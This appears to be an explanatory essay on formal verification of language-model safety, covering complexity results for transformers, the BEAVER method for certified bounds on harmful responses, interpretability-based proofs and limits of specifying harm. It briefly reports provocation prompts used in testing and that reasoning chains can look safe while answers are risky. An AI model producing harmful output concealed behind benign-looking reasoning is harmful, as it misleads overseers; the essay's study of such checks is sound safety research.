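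A written proof about a large language model may be short, even if checking it takes a huge amount of computing. Gross and colleagues describe a language model as a handful of simple operations on massive matrices, so the program is short and the parameters are its data. A proof can leave the work on the data to another program, which only has to be proved correct once.

Their main experiment also shows how misleading it can be to extrapolate from existing tools. A standard tool for simplifying cryptographic code took 11 seconds when each number filled one machine word and 70 minutes when it filled four. By extrapolation, the largest real case, with 17 words, would have taken more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Their redesigned tool generates code for that case in under four minutes.

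The estimate could also be too low. Donaldson (2026) cites a study of large verification projects in which proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

AI has made long proofs much easier to produce since then. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that a set of proofs about ordinary software reached that length in October 2026. The low end of the 2023 estimate is still over 5,000 times longer, but in 2023 the gap was a factor of nearly a million. Length is becoming a weaker objection, but it is much less clear what a proof about a language model would contain.

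### Results from complexity theory

Complexity theory is the study of how hard a problem is for any method, including methods that read the weights. For neural networks, the basic problem is to determine whether any input in one given region produces an output in another. If the second region contains the bad outputs, proving safety means proving that no such input exists.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the whole network is a linear function and the question is easy. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred units. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021)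 shows that this is true even for networks with a single layer. Using low-precision numbers doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that for such networks, with properties stated in terms of individual bits, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still.

For transformers, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied a similar question: given a transformer that accepts or rejects texts, is there any text it accepts? They considered encoders, which read a text without generating one. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

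| Length of the text | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| At most n, with n written in binary | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |
| At most n, with n written in unary | Any | NP-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every transformer. For NEXPTIME-hard problems, no method can find the answer quickly in every case. The last two rows describe the same work but differ in how the limit is written. This matters because complexity theory measures work against the length of the question, and a limit of one million takes 20 digits to write in binary but a million marks in unary.

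Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, found the same pattern in a much simpler system, a ReLU network only four units wide that repeatedly processes its own output. Deciding whether it reaches a given region is NP-complete when the step limit is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete when the limit is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit. A network can therefore be hard to verify even if it is narrow.

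The undecidability result relies on storing unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. If each of the four values had 32 bits, the network could be in at most 2¹²⁸ states between steps, so checking it would take a finite amount of time, though far too long by brute force.

Other results assume that the input text can be any length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each attention head picks out exactly one position. Even with a fixed number of bits, deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

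The proof uses transformers that check whether a text contains a correct count. In the simplest example, a transformer accepts only texts that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter and a separator after each, so the shortest text it accepts has 96 symbols. By combining such counters, Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers of moderate size whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. Testing would never find a text that long, though it also wouldn't fit in any context window.

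According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), two attention layers are enough for undecidability even without information about word order, again if the text can be any length. Undecidability also arises when the response can be any length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows by construction that transformers with the usual softmax attention can carry out any computation if they have unlimited room for a chain of thought. Deciding whether one will ever produce a certain token is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

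Deployed models have a fixed context window, a limit on response length and a fixed number of bits per number, so a finite computation could answer any precise question about one. The undecidability results therefore do not apply to them. The hardness results do apply, but they only rule out a method that is fast for every network, and a property of a particular network may still have a short proof. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Rice's theorem among the limits on verification, but this theorem also rules out only a general method. It generalises Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it stops, and people regularly prove that particular programs stop.

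Verification tools for simple feed-forward networks have improved over a decade and now compete in an annual contest, but Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, all on whether small changes to an input can change the output.

### Exact bounds for a single prompt

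Fixing the prompt removes the problem of too many prompts and leaves the question of how likely a bad response is. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that answers this with bounds that are certain rather than statistical. It builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty response:

1. Take the likeliest branch that is still unresolved.
2. If it is an unfinished response, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a branch for each.
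3. If it is a finished response, have the oracle decide whether it is acceptable.
4. Stop when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

At any moment the tree gives two bounds on the probability P of an acceptable response:

$$P_{\text{low}} = \sum_{\text{finished, acceptable}} P(s), \qquad P_{\text{high}} = 1 - \sum_{\text{finished, unacceptable}} P(s).$$

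The difference between them is the total probability of the unresolved branches, all of which might turn out either way.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list all the files in a folder. The oracle rejects any response containing `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, the finished tree looks like this:

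```
start                      1.00
├─ ls                      0.60
│  ├─ ls -la               0.36
│  │  ├─ (end)             0.30   acceptable
│  │  └─ ls -la .          0.06   unresolved
│  ├─ (end)                0.18   acceptable
│  └─ ls -R                0.06   unresolved
├─ echo                    0.15
│  ├─ echo ~               0.10
│  │  └─ (end)             0.10   acceptable
│  └─ (end)                0.05   unresolved
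├─ rm                      0.12
│  ├─ rm -rf               0.10
│  │  ├─ rm -rf /home      0.09
│  │  │  └─ (end)          0.09   unacceptable
│  │  └─ (end)             0.01   unresolved
│  └─ (end)                0.02   unresolved
├─ chmod                   0.05   unresolved
├─ cat                     0.05   unresolved
└─ (end)                   0.03   unresolved
```

The probabilities of the acceptable responses add up to 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58, and the unacceptable one has probability 0.09. So P lies between 0.58 and 0.91, and establishing this took eight runs of the model. The oracle could have rejected `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appeared, because nothing that follows can make them acceptable. That would have saved three runs and lowered the upper bound to 0.83.

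Expanding the most likely branch first is provably the best strategy. To reach the tolerance, any method of this kind must expand every unfinished branch whose probability is above the tolerance, and this strategy expands no others. Partial responses of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. Responses of up to 32 tokens therefore require fewer than 32,000 runs, even though there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible responses of that length.

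Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 300 prompts for each of three tasks, adding instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an unacceptable response was certainly above 10%, and safe if it was certainly 10% or less. These are the results for two of the tasks, toxic language and insecure code:

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Code: risky / safe / undecided |
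|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The number of parameters was not an obstacle here. On toxicity, the 70-billion-parameter model needed an average of 511 runs per prompt, compared with 595 for the 12-billion-parameter model, though each run takes more computation in a larger model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes. The method doesn't require an explanation of why the model assigns the probabilities it does, so the amount of work depends on how widely spread the model's responses are.

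It left many prompts undecided, including 40–54% of those on code. To prove a prompt safe, the program has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of 90%. Proving a prompt risky is easier, because it takes unacceptable responses with a total probability of just over 10%.

BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method on toxicity, and 1.2 times as many on code. But the sampling method was also required to give certain results, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew, which is slow when each one is very unlikely. Ordinary sampling would have found most of these prompts quickly. Gemma's continuations were toxic at least 68% of the time on average, and if a prompt's true rate were 10%, six toxic responses in ten would occur only about once in 7,000 tries. BEAVER leaves no such chance of error, but that advantage matters less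 when the aim is just to find risky prompts.

Long responses are a more serious limitation. If every token in a response has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole response falls below the tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. The program would stop before reaching the end of a longer answer, even one this predictable, and the bounds would stay close to 0 and 1. The experiments used responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens.

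For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of thought and computed bounds only for the answer that followed each one. In two such models, 22% and 49% of the chains that contained secure draft code led to answers certified as risky, so reading the chains would not have revealed those risks.

Each bound applies to one prompt, one oracle, one set of weights and one way of sampling tokens. To generalise across prompts, the researchers used statistics. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model in a task about leaking private email addresses. That guarantee depends on the choice of collection, just as sampling bounds do. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it works for open models and for developers checking their own, but not for outsiders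 who see only responses.

### Proofs that use the model's mechanism

A proof about every input needs reasons that cover many inputs at once. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's weights compute, might supply them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

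Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 63 and K is 4. Running the model on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million inputs and counting the right answers proves its accuracy, but the proof is long. A shorter proof could use the way the model works, by showing that attention is always higher on the larger of two numbers and that the model outputs the number with the most attention. Checking attention on each pair of numbers takes only 64² = 4,096 comparisons.

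A proof that uses this shortcut has to allow for the worst case in everything it doesn't calculate exactly, such as the small amount of attention that goes to the other numbers. The accuracy it guarantees is therefore usually lower than the model's real accuracy.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random seeds, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. So proof length depends on both a model's size and how well someone understands it, which challenges the idea that a proof must grow in step with the parameter count. But these proofs guarantee the share of inputs a model gets right, which is weaker than a claim about every input.

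The researchers identify small errors that follow no pattern as the main obstacle. No explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and in a worst-case proof the unexplained errors compound from one part of the network to the next. For example, if each layer can multiply the possible error by 1.5, ten layers can multiply it by about 58 and fifty layers by more than 600 million. The bound then becomes useless, even if the true errors mostly cancel out.

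Such a proof would also have to start from an explanation of how the model works, and large language models have no such explanation. Induction heads are among their best-understood parts, but they account for only some of what a model does with its prompt. By contrast, one sentence can completely specify the task of picking the largest number.

### Transformers as weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a kind of machine that mathematicians already know how to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and a table of numbers for each token. To score a text, it starts with a row of numbers λ, multiplies it by the table for each token in turn, and finishes with a column μ:

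$$f(w_1 \dots w_n) = \lambda\, A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\, \mu.$$

Standard algorithms can compare two such machines or combine one with a rule that its output should follow.

The translation has two stages. The first rewrites attention as a process that reads one token at a time. Attention computes an average of values vᵢ with weights proportional to e to the power sᵢ, where sᵢ measures how relevant token i is to the current one. A program can update such an average as it goes. If Z is the sum of the weights so far and a is the average so far, the next token changes them to

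$$Z' = Z + e^{s_i}, \qquad a' = \frac{Z a + e^{s_i} v_i}{Z'}.$$

This is exact, but the relevance scores depend on the attending token, which is the last one in the text. The process therefore requires the last token before it can start on the first, and it has to restart for every new position.

The second stage builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. A small automaton can reproduce the table exactly if the rows are all combinations of a few basic patterns, and approximately, with bounded error, if they are close to such combinations.

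The table grows with the number of possible prompts. With GPT-3's vocabulary and θ = 2, it has 2.5 billion rows and 2.5 billion columns, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, and it describes texts of at most four tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the required computation grows exponentially with θ and that this kept them from trying the method on a real transformer. Their construction also covers only a single attention layer, whereas large models have dozens of layers with other processing in between.

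A better algorithm might avoid building the whole table, but the automaton could still be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for some transformers, every equivalent ordinary automaton is at least doubly exponentially larger. That result concerns automata without weights and transformers that count to enormous numbers. Language models may be easier to translate into automata, but nobody has shown that they are.

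### Why proofs about software do not carry over

Proofs about ordinary programs have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a particular mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

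There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs under 64 MB, far more than the 10⁹⁶²⁸ prompts that fill GPT-3's context window. So a huge number of inputs does not by itself make a proof infeasible.

Until recently, the obstacle to proving software correct was the labour of writing the proofs. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. A language model can now write such proofs, and a separate program checks every step, so a mistake by the model wastes time but cannot get a false proof accepted. Donaldson is less sure that AI will help with fully automatic verification, where the problem is the number of cases to explore, which a clever model cannot reduce.

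Making proofs easier to write helps most when people already have some idea why a program works. Programmers usually do, because they write code in parts, each with a purpose. A proof states their reasons in full, and if the reasons turn out to be wrong, someone can fix the faulty lines and try again. Training produces billions of weights with no explanation of why they work, and the usual fix, further training, can change all of them at once. Even for ordinary software, updating the proofs after a change can take a lot of work. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of work on its proofs.

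The other difficulty is specifying the property to be proved. "The program does not crash" has an exact meaning once someone has described the machine, but Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They replace it with something a program can decide, such as whether a toxicity classifier gives a response a score of 0.5 or more. A proof can then be correct even though the classifier misses a cruel remark in polite language. Their oracles also take only the response as input, so they would have to treat "Yes, you can take both together" the same way whether it is about two vitamins, where it may be good advice, or two medicines, where it may be deadly.

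A proof checker cannot detect this kind of mistake. As Donaldson points out, it confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but people must still check that the theorem states what they want. More computing power or a better prover would not settle which responses count as harmful.

Some narrower properties avoid the problem because they can be stated exactly, such as whether a response contains any of a list of email addresses or ends within a given number of tokens. Donaldson's own project, Keystone, aims at another, the correctness of the software that runs language models for users. This software has a precise specification because the weights and the preceding tokens determine the next-token probabilities exactly. A proof could establish that all the optimizations that speed up the software leave those probabilities unchanged, but it would hold equally for a model that gives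 harmful answers.
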